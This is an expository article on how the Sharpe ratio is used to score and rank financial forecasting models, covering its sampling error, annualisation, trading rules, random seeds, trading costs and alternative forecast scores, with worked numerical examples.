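# The Sharpe ratio as a score for forecasting models: sampling error, random seeds, trading costs and small differences

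## How a forecast is turned into a Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio measures an investment strategy's performance as the average of its returns above cash, divided by their volatility. The economist William Sharpe introduced it in 1966 to compare mutual funds, and machine-learning researchers now also use it to rank forecasting models. Each model predicts the returns of stocks, currencies or futures contracts, and the researchers apply a trading rule to those predictions over past dates. The model whose simulated trades earned the highest ratio ranks first. The score therefore depends on the trading rule and the dates as well as on the forecast.

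### The ratio and its two definitions

A return is the gain on a holding over some interval, as a share of its value at the start. A stock that rises from 100 to 101 in a day returns 1%. The excess return is what remains after subtracting what cash earned over the same interval, so if cash pays 0.02% a day, the stock's excess return is 0.98%. Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, roughly the distance between a typical day and the average day. For n daily excess returns x₁ to xₙ, the daily Sharpe ratio is

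SR = m / s

where m = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n and s = √[((x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²) / (n − 1)].

Sharpe's list of publications, *Online Articles and Papers*, includes the two founding texts, *Mutual Fund Performance* (*The Journal of Business*, January 1966) and *The Sharpe Ratio* (*The Journal of Portfolio Management*, autumn 1994). The 1966 paper called the measure a reward-to-variability ratio. According to the statistician Steven Pav's *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, Sharpe conceded in that paper that predictions of return and volatility would be ideal, but he used past values because nobody could supply satisfactory predictions. Pav writes the 1966 ratio without a cash rate. This seems to be a simplification, since Gregory Gundersen's blog post, also titled *The Sharpe Ratio*, quotes Sharpe's later recollection that the original benchmark was a riskless security.

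In the later paper Sharpe widened the definition to use the difference between a fund's return and that of any benchmark. When the benchmark is not cash, many practitioners call the result an information ratio, and it can differ greatly from the Sharpe ratio. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, tested 16 forecasting architectures on futures. Their best model had a Sharpe ratio of 2.40 by itself and an information ratio of 0.85 against a portfolio that passively held long positions.

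Papers nearly always quote the Sharpe ratio per year. Over q days, the mean total return is q × m. If daily returns are independent, their variances also add up, so the standard deviation is √q × s and the ratio is √q times the daily one. A year has about 252 trading days, so researchers multiply the daily ratio by √252, or 15.87. A daily ratio of 0.1 becomes 1.59 a year. Strictly, the ratio has a unit, "per square root of a year". Pav (2021), in *Using SharpeR*, would prefer that papers state it, because leaving it out invites confusion between daily, monthly and annual figures.

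The square-root rule fails when returns depend on earlier returns. Write ρₖ for the correlation between returns k periods apart. The correct multiplier is then

q / √[q + 2 × ((q − 1)ρ₁ + (q − 2)ρ₂ + … + ρ₍q₋₁₎)]

which reduces to √q when every ρ is zero. Take monthly returns with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring months and none beyond. The multiplier is 12 / √18.6 = 2.78, where the usual √12 gives 3.46, an overstatement of about a quarter. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, found that this effect could overstate a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for it could change the ranking of funds dramatically.

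### From forecast to daily return

To earn a return from forecasts, a trader needs a position rule, which converts the day's forecasts into a weight for each asset. The weight is the share of capital invested in that asset. A negative weight is a short position, in which the trader sells a borrowed asset and profits if its price falls. The portfolio's return on the next day is the sum, over all assets, of weight times return.

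This sum is exact for ordinary percentage returns, including those on short positions. It is not exact for logarithmic returns, which can be added over time but not across assets. Pav notes that there is no clear standard for which kind to use in a Sharpe ratio, and that people often apply the portfolio sum to logarithmic returns anyway.

One of the two common position rules, the long-short decile portfolio, suits a large set of stocks. Zhang, Cheng and Leung (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios*, had 15 models predict next-day returns for thousands of US stocks. Each day they sorted the stocks by forecast, bought the top tenth in equal amounts and sold short the bottom tenth. The day's return is the average return of the stocks bought minus the average return of the stocks sold short.

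The portfolio depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding five percentage points to every forecast would leave it unchanged while making the forecasts much less accurate. This helps explain how a model with poor squared-error accuracy can have a high Sharpe ratio. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested CatBoost, a model built from many decision trees, on daily US stock returns. Its out-of-sample R², a measure of squared-error accuracy on which a naive forecast scores zero, was slightly negative, and it predicted the direction of returns correctly about 51% of the time. Its long-short portfolios, rebalanced daily, had Sharpe ratios between 5.70 and 6.72 before trading costs.

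The other rule sizes a position in each asset separately, and researchers often use it for futures. In the version that Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues used, the model issues a signal ŷ between −1 (fully short) and 1 (fully long), and the weight is

w = ŷ × (target volatility / the asset's recent volatility).

With a volatility target of 10% a year, a signal of 0.5 puts 25% of capital into a future with 20% volatility and 100% into a bond future with 5% volatility. Less volatile assets get larger positions so that each asset contributes a similar amount of risk. The day's portfolio return is the average, over all assets, of the position w times the next day's return. These models are trained to maximise the Sharpe ratio directly, so the network outputs a position rather than a return forecast in the ordinary sense.

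### A worked example

The table gives invented figures for five assets over five days. Each cell shows the forecast and then the return that followed, both in per cent. The long-short column shows the return from buying the asset with the highest forecast and selling short the one with the lowest, each with the whole of capital. In the scaled column, the signal is the forecast divided by 0.5%, and all five assets are assumed to have exactly the target volatility, so the day's return is the average of signal times return.

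| Day | A | B | C | D | E | Long-short | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 / 1.0 | 0.1 / −0.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | −0.1 / 0.1 | −0.3 / 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.2 / −0.5 | 0.3 / −0.4 | −0.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | −0.2 / 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.112 |
| 3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | −0.1 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.2 | −0.4 / −0.3 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.068 |
| 4 | −0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.1 / −0.4 | −0.1 / 0.5 | 0.0 / −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.044 |
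| 5 | 0.1 / −0.2 | −0.3 / −0.1 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.3 | −0.1 / 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

On day 1 the long-short rule buys A, which gains 1.0%, and shorts E, which rises 0.2%, for a return of 0.8%. Over the five days its mean return is 0.20% and its standard deviation is 0.552%. The daily ratio is therefore 0.362, and multiplying by √252 gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 5.75. With the same forecasts and market returns, the scaled rule has a mean of 0.0096% and a standard deviation of 0.0924%, for a daily ratio of 0.104 and an annual one of 1.65.

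Other choices change the result just as easily. Holding the first day's pair, long A and short E, for all five days lowers the long-short ratio from 5.75 to 0.49. Starting the test one day later gives a ratio of 1.57.

The deduction for the return on cash is easier to get wrong. In a long-short portfolio the short sales pay for the purchases, and a futures position needs collateral but no purchase money, so both returns are already excess returns. Deducting 0.02% a day for cash anyway lowers the long-short ratio to 5.17 and the scaled ratio from 1.65 to −1.79. The scaled ratio turns negative because that portfolio's returns are so small.

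The five-day example exaggerates these effects, but the same choices matter in tests that run for years. Zhang and colleagues also scored their decile portfolios with larger companies weighted more heavily, without changing the forecasts or the choice of stocks. The Sharpe ratio rose from 3.88 to 7.95 for a ridge regression (a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) and fell from 2.48 to −1.51 for an ordinary linear regression. When they moved the start of the test from March 2020 to January 2021, the ratio for a GRU, a type of recurrent neural network, fell from 0.28 to −0.34.

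Researchers also choose whether to deduct trading costs. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues set them to zero in their main evaluation and examined them separately, while Zhang and colleagues reported ratios both before costs (gross) and after costs (net).

### The link to the t-statistic

If market history ran again many times with the same underlying odds, a strategy's measured Sharpe ratio would differ each time. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured ratio and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured value, and about 95 out of 100 correctly built intervals will contain the true value.

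The Sharpe ratio has a close relative in elementary statistics. To test whether a true mean is zero, a statistician divides the sample mean by its standard error, s / √n, and calls the result the t-statistic:

t = m / (s / √n) = √n × (m / s) = √n × SR

The t-statistic is thus the daily Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of days, or the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years. Pav remarks that most practitioners seem unaware of this relationship, and that Sharpe apparently missed it in 1966. A t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is significant by the usual 5% convention.

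For the long-short rule in the example, t = √5 × 0.362 = 0.81. The five days of data are therefore weak evidence that the true mean is above zero, even though an annual Sharpe ratio of 5.75 would be exceptional for a fund. Pav (2021) gives a more realistic example, a strategy with an annual ratio of 1.3 over 1,200 daily observations. Its t-statistic is 2.8 and the standard error of the annual ratio is 0.46, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.2. This is good evidence that the strategy has some edge, but the size of that edge remains uncertain.

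### Test windows, seeds and the usual results table

A model can memorise the past, so researchers score it on a test window, a stretch of dates kept out of training. Splitting the data once gives one test window. A walk-forward test makes better use of a long history. Researchers train the model on the past, test it on the next block of dates, then move forward and repeat, joining the test blocks into a single record. Rahimikia and colleagues retrained their models for each year on all the data up to a cutoff. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues started with training data from 1990 to 2010 and tested on 2010 to 2024.

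Training also involves chance, because a neural network starts from random weights and usually processes its training data in random order. The computer generates these choices from a number called the random seed. Running the same code with another seed gives a somewhat different model, so its forecasts and Sharpe ratio also differ. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) follows a common protocol of fixing each model's settings first and then training it three times, with seeds 123, 456 and 789. Even with the same seed, results may differ very slightly from one graphics processor to another.

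A results table in a machine-learning paper typically has one row per model, with columns for annual return, Sharpe ratio and perhaps the worst loss along the way. Each row is often based on only a few seeds and one test window. The best counts come from research on trading with large language models. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Henry Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers from a curated collection, 75 of which contained a trading test. The median test window was 12 months, and 51% of the tests deducted no trading costs. Papers that reported repeated runs with different seeds typically used three to five seeds. Zhang could establish that the language model's training data ended before the test began in only 24 of the 75 papers, so in many of the others the model may have read about the period it was supposed to predict.

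Language models coded the papers in this audit, though a script checked every supporting quotation against the paper's text. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026), a smaller review, also found that most papers used short tests. Of the 10 eligible papers that used real market prices, 8 had no continuous test of at least 365 days.

Over one year, or 252 daily returns, the annual Sharpe ratio equals the t-statistic of the average return. A model tested over the median window of one year therefore needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2 for its average return to differ significantly from zero in the usual test.

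## Three views on scoring forecasts by the Sharpe ratio

Researchers disagree about whether the Sharpe ratio is too noisy to rank forecasting models. Some defend it because people forecast markets to earn money, and the ratio measures those earnings against their risk. Others would leave out the simulated trades and score the forecasts directly. A third group would keep the ratio, provided that researchers also report its uncertainty.

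### Judging a forecast by what it earns

Companies pay for professional economic forecasts even though, by the usual error measures, a naive model often does about as well. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that those measures may not be closely related to profit. They calculated what different forecasts would have earned and found only a very weak relationship between profits and average errors. A later paper, *Professional economic forecasts*, favours directional accuracy, which is how often a forecast gets the direction of change right. Directional accuracy correlates highly with profits from interest-rate forecasts, and professional forecasts of gross national product clearly beat the cheaper alternatives on this measure.

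The forecast with the smaller error is not always the more profitable one. Suppose a share rises by 0.1%. A forecast of −0.1% misses by only 0.2 percentage points but leads the trader to sell, while a forecast of 3% misses by 2.9 points but leads the trader to buy. The Economics Network, which supports university teachers of economics, gives an extreme classroom example of two forecasts with mean squared errors of 11 and 44,558. Only the one with the larger error shows skill at predicting direction in a statistical test.

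*Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* makes the general case for evaluating forecasts in terms of the decisions they serve. In one of its settings, with two possible states of the world and two actions, the decision-maker acts when the forecast probability passes a threshold that depends on the gains and losses at stake. An error that leaves the forecast on the correct side of the threshold causes no loss.

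The same reasoning explains how a forecast with almost no measurable accuracy can be valuable. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − r̂ₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − r̄ₜ)²

where rₜ is the return in month t, r̂ₜ is the forecast and r̄ₜ is the average of all earlier returns. An R² of 1% means that the forecast's squared errors are 1% smaller than those of the historical average.

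To find what such a forecast is worth, they split the next excess return into a constant μ, a predictable part xₜ and an unpredictable shock. They then considered an investor who weighs average return against variance, with risk aversion a. An investor who cannot see xₜ holds a constant share of wealth in stocks and earns S²/a on average, where S is the Sharpe ratio of the stock market. An investor who can see xₜ holds more stock when prospects are good, and earns

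(1/a) × (S² + R²) / (1 − R²).

The proportional gain from seeing the forecast is therefore

[R² / (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) / S²]

which is close to R²/S² when both are small. An R² thus looks large or small only in comparison with the squared Sharpe ratio over the same interval.

In US data from 1871, the stock market's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so its square, S², is about 1.2%. One of the better predictors, the ratio of ten-year average earnings to the share price, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. Dividing 0.43 by 1.2 gives a 36% increase in average return, and the exact formula gives 37%. By the exact formula, an R² of 1% would raise the average return by 88%.

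Campbell and Thompson point out that part of this gain comes from taking more risk. In their model the variance of the informed investor's returns rises roughly in proportion to the average return, so the Sharpe ratio rises only with its square root. A 37% higher return means a Sharpe ratio about 17% higher, or 0.44 a year compared with the market's 0.37. With an R² of 1% it would be about 0.51. The calculation leaves out trading costs. Campbell and Thompson also warn that a regression with a large R² would be "too profitable to believe", and this warning applies to many newer papers.

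With many assets, small advantages can add up to much more. The usual measure of skill is then the information coefficient (IC), the correlation across assets between the forecasts and the returns that follow. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed a rule known as the fundamental law of active management. In its simplest form,

annual Sharpe ratio ≈ IC × √(number of independent bets a year).

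For a manager measured against a benchmark, the left side is the information ratio. The square root comes from diversification. With N equal and independent bets, the expected profit is N times that of a single bet, but the standard deviation is only √N times as large.

A forecaster who picks the right direction 51% of the time, on bets that win or lose equal amounts, has an information coefficient of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. Reaching a Sharpe ratio of 6 then takes (6 / 0.02)² = 90,000 independent bets a year, or 357 every trading day. A model that ranks thousands of stocks daily might come close to that number. The CatBoost model that Rahimikia and colleagues tested was right about 51% of the time and had a Sharpe ratio of around 6 before costs. This agrees only roughly with the calculation, because stocks move together, so the bets are not independent, and a decile portfolio trades only a fifth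 of the stocks.

### Scoring the forecasts themselves

Those who prefer forecast scores object that the Sharpe ratio depends on the trading rule as well as the forecasts. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of model. When Zhang, Cheng and Leung gave larger companies more weight in their portfolios, one model's Sharpe ratio doubled and another's turned negative, although the forecasts were the same.

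A trading rule also discards information. A decile portfolio's return doesn't depend on how well the model ordered the middle 80% of stocks. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 50 cents, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same purchase and the same profit, though at least one of them must be badly wrong.

A score based on squared error can distinguish between forecasts that lead to the same bet. For yes-or-no events, this is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 60%. A forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and a forecast of 100% has one of 0.40. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that the true probability has a better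 expected score than any other forecast. With fixed-size bets, forecasting the true probability also gives the highest average profit, but any other forecast on the same side of the market price gives the same profit.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the same example, a forecast of 60% scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the event happens and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it does not. A forecast of 100% scores zero if the event happens and minus infinity otherwise, a harsh penalty for false certainty. For returns, a model can forecast a whole distribution. If it is a normal distribution with mean m and volatility s, the log score of a return r is

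−ln(s√(2π)) − (r − m)² / (2s²).

A model can improve this score by predicting volatility better, even if it predicts direction no more accurately. An investor could use such a forecast to decide how large a position to take, but a rule that buys and sells fixed amounts would earn nothing from it.

The information coefficient is a forecast score, and it is the closest one to a stock-picker's task because it depends on how the model orders the assets. Like a decile portfolio, it is not affected by an error shared by all forecasts on a date, whereas squared error includes that error in full.

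To check whether one model's better score could be luck, forecasters usually turn to the Diebold-Mariano test. For each date t, let dₜ be the loss of model A minus the loss of model B, where the loss may be squared error, absolute error or a log score with its sign reversed. If d̄ is the average over n dates, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V / n), with V = c₀ + 2 × (c₁ + … + c₍h₋₁₎).

Here h is the forecast horizon in days, c₀ is the variance of dₜ and cₖ is the covariance between values k days apart. The covariance terms are needed because 20-day forecasts made on successive days share 19 days, so their errors are far from independent. Researchers read the result like a t-statistic.

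The statistic tends to be too large in small samples. A standard correction multiplies it by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n], which is 0.90 for n = 200 days and a horizon of h = 20 days. The tester then compares the result with a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal.

### Keeping the ratio and reporting its uncertainty

Lo's 2002 paper on the statistics of Sharpe ratios treated the ratio as an estimate like any other, with a standard error that depends on the length of the record and the behaviour of the returns. On this view, a noisy Sharpe ratio can still be used to score models, but it is a mistake to rank them by ratios reported to two decimal places without a confidence interval.

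The fullest recent statement comes from López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*. They call the Sharpe ratio the dominant measure of investment skill and the usual inference from it "routinely flawed", and they list five pitfalls:

1. Researchers report the ratio without its statistical significance.
2. They assume that returns are independent and follow one normal distribution, which biases the inference.
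3. They ignore the power of the test, meaning its chance of detecting a real edge, and the length of record it needs.
4. They read a p-value as the probability that the strategy has no edge.
5. They do not correct for having tried many strategies and selected the best.

The third and fourth pitfalls make each other worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strategies have a real edge, and that a test with a 5% false-positive rate has 80% power. The test will pick out 80 of the real strategies and 45 of the 900 worthless ones, so 36% of its discoveries are false, even though each has a p-value below 5%. If short records reduce the power to 30%, the test will pick out only 30 real strategies and the same 45 worthless ones, so 60% of its discoveries are false.

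López de Prado and colleagues addressed the second pitfall by deriving an approximate formula for the ratio's sampling distribution when returns are both non-normal and correlated over time. An earlier guide, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd's *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, covers related tools, including a minimum track record length and the deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the number of strategies tried. They write that the ratio becomes "a powerful generator of false discoveries" without such corrections, but they consider it useful with them for ranking managers, choosing strategies and allocating assets.

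One reason to keep a portfolio measure such as the Sharpe ratio is that an investor suffers most when forecasts fail on many assets at once. The volatility in the Sharpe ratio includes that risk, but average squared error misses it because it treats each asset separately.

### How much noise the trading rule adds

If trading rules were the main source of noise, scoring the forecasts directly would remove most of it. One way to check is to look at a portfolio that uses the whole ranking. Suppose that it holds every asset in proportion to how far its forecast rank lies above or below the middle, so that the positions add up to zero. The return on day t is then exactly

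Rₜ = K × ICₜ × Dₜ

where Dₜ is the standard deviation of that day's returns across assets, ICₜ is the correlation between forecast ranks and returns, and K is a constant that depends on the number of assets and the overall size of the positions. This holds because multiplying ranks by returns and adding up gives a covariance, and a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the ranks is the same every day, so it becomes part of K.

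If Dₜ were also the same every day, it would cancel when the mean return is divided by the standard deviation of returns. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio would then be exactly the mean information coefficient divided by the standard deviation of the information coefficient.

The five-day example from the previous section shows how close the two can be. The weights, from highest forecast to lowest, are 2/3, 1/3, 0, −1/3 and −2/3.

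| Day | Information coefficient | Standard deviation across assets (%) | Return of rank portfolio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.88 | 0.34 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 4 | −0.49 | 0.35 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The information coefficient has a mean of −0.052 and a standard deviation of 0.614. Their ratio is −0.084 a day, or −1.34 a year. The portfolio that uses every rank has almost the same annual Sharpe ratio, −1.41. Trading only the top and bottom assets on the same forecasts gave a Sharpe ratio of 5.75. The critics are therefore right that an arbitrary rule can reverse the result, at least over five days and five assets. But a rule that uses every rank adds little noise of its own, so its returns are good or bad on the same days as the forecasts.

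Qian and Hua (2004), in *Active Risk and Information Ratio*, reached the same ratio from the investor's perspective. A fund's risk model estimates how far the fund may stray from its benchmark, but it leaves out a risk specific to each strategy, which comes from changes in the information coefficient over time. Qian and Hua found that actual risk is in many cases significantly higher than the model's estimate, and that dividing the mean information coefficient by its standard deviation gives a more consistent estimate of the information ratio.

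This puts a limit on the fundamental law. Ding and Martin (2017), in *The fundamental law of active management*, rebuilt the law with information coefficients that vary randomly around a constant mean. If the true coefficient has a standard deviation of v over time, the measured one, across N independent assets, has a variance of about v² + 1/N. The ratio per period is then roughly

mean IC / √(v² + 1/N).

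When v = 0, this is the original law. A monthly forecast of 1,000 stocks with a mean information coefficient of 0.02 has an annual ratio of 2.19 if skill is constant. If v is 0.05, the ratio is 1.17, and adding stocks cannot raise it above 1.39. This variation in skill affects the forecast score as much as the trading result, and only more dates can average it out.

Error-based scores have the same problem. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, treats the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss as a return and calculates its Sharpe ratio. When forecast errors are uncorrelated over time, this ratio is proportional to the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic. Without the covariance terms, V is the variance of dₜ, so DM = √n × (d̄ / standard deviation of dₜ), which is also how a t-statistic relates to an ordinary Sharpe ratio.

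If a model's daily advantage in squared error averages a tenth of its standard deviation, a year of 252 forecasts gives a test statistic of 1.59, which is not significant. To reach 2 in a year, the loss differences need an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 2, just as a trading strategy's returns would. A forecast score is easier to test only if the model's advantage in accuracy is steadier than its advantage in profit, which varies from case to case.

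Goulet Coulombe also shows that ranking forecasts by average accuracy can mislead even when no trading is involved. Several machine-learning models reduced squared error in forecasts of US economic growth at the shortest horizon by more than the forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters did. But the professionals reduced error much more reliably, because they rarely made disastrous errors.

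Differences in accuracy at forecasting financial returns are often too small to rank the leading models. In *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026) compared six models pretrained on large collections of time series with five neural networks trained on each stock separately. The ten tasks were to forecast the returns of five large US companies over 20 business days, with two versions for each company. The pretrained models won eight. But the test covered only about 200 business days, and the half-width of the confidence interval for a difference in error was about as large as the differences between the top models.

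Even a forecast of zero was hard to beat. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin report ten Diebold-Mariano tests against it, two for each company. Only two of the ten were significant, both with a p-value of 0.042. They did not correct for the number of tests, and neither result would pass the simplest correction, which would require a p-value below 0.005.

The ranking may have another flaw. For Apple, the winning model had an average error of 0.0104 and did 2.9% worse than the zero forecast, while the Chronos model had a larger error of 0.0121 and did 0.5% better. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the zero forecast's error was 0.0101 in one case and 0.0121 in the other. Either the two models were tested on different dates, or the percentages come from a different kind of average. Forecast scores also depend on choices, but usually on fewer than trading results do.

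### Cases where the scores disagree

*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) introduced two pretrained forecasting models, t0-alpha and its larger successor, t0-beta. An outside company, Macrocosm, tested them and several competing models on hourly electricity prices in Texas from January 2024 to May 2026. Each morning the models forecast the next day's real-time prices in four zones. A trading rule then bet on the gap between the real-time and day-ahead market prices.

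The table shows the results, with mean absolute error in dollars per megawatt-hour. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual price, and lower is better. The Sharpe ratio is calculated from daily profits in dollars on a fixed trade size. The lagged-price forecast repeats the latest complete day's prices, and the always-short rule sells in the day-ahead market every hour without using a forecast.

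| Forecaster | Mean absolute error | CRPS | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 13.78 | 10.94 | 1.47 |
| Chronos-2 | 13.90 | 11.11 | 1.25 |
| t0-beta | 14.46 | 11.37 | 1.29 |
| t0-alpha | 14.55 | 11.50 | 1.34 |
| TiRex-2 | 15.22 | 12.08 | 0.97 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 16.76 | 13.26 | 0.97 |
| Lagged price | 23.57 | – | 1.27 |
| Always short | – | – | 0.96 |

The larger model, t0-beta, has better forecast scores than t0-alpha but a lower Sharpe ratio, though the differences are only 0.6% in absolute error and 0.05 in the ratio. Over 29 months, each model's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.6. The two models share much of that error because they trade on the same prices, but a gap of 0.05 is still very weak evidence that t0-alpha is better for trading.

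The lagged-price forecast is a more serious challenge to error measures. Its average error is 63% larger than t0-beta's, yet its Sharpe ratio is almost the same as t0-beta's and slightly higher than that of Chronos-2, the second most accurate model. This is roughly what Leitch and Tanner would have expected. But the always-short rule, with a ratio of 0.96, is a problem for those who judge forecasts by profit. Macrocosm suggests that some of the profit may come from persistent differences between the two markets, which anyone could have exploited without forecasting. It also chose each model's trading rule from five after seeing the results, which raises every ratio except that of the always-short rule.

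Yang and colleagues found wider disagreement among language models. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. They compared 23 language models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. The trading rule puts $1 on "yes" if the model's probability is above the market price, and $1 on "no" otherwise.

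GPT-5, set to high reasoning effort, had the best Brier score, 0.184, but ranked 11th by Sharpe ratio. OpenAI's o3 had the best Sharpe ratio and ranked fifth by Brier score. The table also ranks the market's own prices. Across the 23 models, the two rankings correlate at only about 0.38.

Part of the explanation is that a forecaster profits on average only when the forecast is on the same side of the market price as the true probability, and a more accurate forecast can be on the wrong side. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 60% and the market price is 50 cents. A forecast of 45% has an expected Brier score of 0.26, better than the 0.33 of a forecast of 90%. But the first forecaster bets on "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second bets on "yes" and gains 10 cents.

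There are also reasons to distrust this particular ranking by Sharpe ratio. No model made money, so all the ratios are negative, and for the same average loss, higher volatility raises the ratio. A strategy that loses an average of 5 cents per bet with a volatility of $1 has a ratio of −0.05. Another that loses the same amount with a volatility of $4 has a ratio of −0.0125 and so ranks higher, though few people would prefer it. This may be why GPT-5 at its default setting got back 89 cents per dollar and ranked second by Sharpe ratio, while the high-effort version got back 94 cents and ranked 11th. The Sharpe ratio and the return per dollar may also rank models differently because one averages over events and the other over the separate contracts within them.

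Chance could account for much of the rest. The ratios, which are per event and not annualised, are −0.013 for o3 and −0.044 for GPT-5 at high effort. With 1,367 events, each has a standard error of about 0.027, so the drop from first place to 11th is only slightly more than one standard error. The two models' Brier scores are hardly more decisive, at 0.184 and 0.188, with 95% intervals of ±0.006 and ±0.005.

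### The questions of fact

Much of this dispute depends on quantities that researchers can measure, such as how far a Sharpe ratio from a few years of data is from the true ratio, and how much of that error cancels when two models trade on the same dates. If most of it cancels, small differences in profit may reflect real differences between the models, and the case for switching to forecast scores is weaker.

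The effect of the random seed also matters, because a lucky training run can improve both a model's forecasts and its profits. Trading costs are relevant to the claim that a Sharpe ratio measures what a forecast is worth, because they may lower every model's ratio by a similar amount or change which model ranks first. The more configurations a team has tried, the more of its best ratio is likely to be luck.

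The most direct test of whether profits or forecast scores are the better way to rank models would use two successive periods. Researchers would rank the models by profit and by forecast score in the first period, then check which ranking better predicts the models' earnings after costs in the second.

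## How uncertain one Sharpe ratio is

After one year of daily trading, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1. A model with a measured ratio of 1.5 could easily have a true ratio of zero or 3. The error is similar for almost any daily strategy because it depends mainly on the length of the test.

### The formula for independent normal returns

Lo derived the standard error under several sets of assumptions. In the simplest case, a strategy has N returns that are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The true ratio per period is S = μ/σ, and m/s is the estimate of it. The delta method works out how much small errors in m and s change the ratio:

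1. The sample mean m has a variance of σ²/N.
2. The sample standard deviation s has a variance of about σ²/(2N).
3. A small error in m changes the ratio by 1/σ times the error. A small error in s changes it by −S/σ times the error.
4. With normal returns, the errors in m and s are independent, so their contributions to the variance add up.

The variance of the estimated ratio is therefore

(1/σ²) × (σ²/N) + (S²/σ²) × (σ²/(2N)) = (1 + S²/2) / N.

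Now let n be the number of returns a year and T the number of years, so that N = nT. The annual ratio is A = √n × S. Multiplying an estimate by √n multiplies its variance by n, and S² equals A²/n, so the annual ratio has a standard error of

√[(1 + A²/(2n)) / T].

With daily data, n is 252, so the term A²/(2n) is 0.002 for an annual ratio of 1 and 0.018 for a ratio of 3. For most strategies, the standard error is therefore within 1% of 1/√T, where T is the number of years.

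| Length of test | Standard error of annual ratio | 95% interval for a measured ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 3.4 | −5.6 to 7.6 |
| 63 days | 2.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| 252 days | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| 504 days | 0.71 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 10 years | 0.32 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 15 years | 0.26 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

A one-month test is almost useless for showing that a strategy has an edge, because even a measured ratio of 3 is less than one standard error from zero. A long test can show this for a good strategy. For example, the best futures model of Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues had a ratio of 2.40 over about 15 years, which gives an interval from 1.9 to 2.9.

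Halving the error takes four times as much data, and market records are soon too short to supply it. The slides *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* give an annual ratio of 0.61 for the US stock market over 1,128 months, or 94 years. Even with that much data, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.10.

### More frequent data and the unit trap

Using hourly returns instead of daily ones barely reduces the error, as the economist Robert Merton explained in 1980. If a share rises from 100 to 150 in five years, its average logarithmic return is 8.1% a year, however often the price is recorded in between, because the average depends only on the first and last prices.

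More frequent returns give a more precise estimate of volatility, because every movement along the way is informative. For a strategy with a volatility of 20% a year and a ten-year record, the standard error of the average annual return is 6.3 percentage points at any frequency. The standard error of volatility is 1.3 points with monthly returns and 0.3 points with daily returns. In the annual formula, the 1 comes from the error in the mean and A²/(2n) from the error in the volatility. Raising n shrinks only A²/(2n), so the standard error can't fall below 1/√T.

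The per-period formula is easy to misuse because S must match the frequency of the N returns, so daily returns need a daily ratio. Suppose a strategy has an annual ratio of 2 over five years, or 1,260 days. Its daily ratio is 0.126, and the formula gives a daily standard error of 0.0283. Multiplying by √252 gives the annual standard error, 0.45. A researcher who puts the annual ratio of 2 into the formula gets √(3 / 1,260) = 0.05, about a ninth of the correct value. Multiplying that by √252 gives 0.77, which is too large.

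That last figure would be correct for a record of five annual returns, since n would then be 1. With 60 monthly returns the standard error would be 0.48. The error depends on the frequency of the data, even for the same strategy over the same years, because five annual returns are a poor basis for estimating volatility. This dependence is therefore not a valid objection to the conventional formulas.

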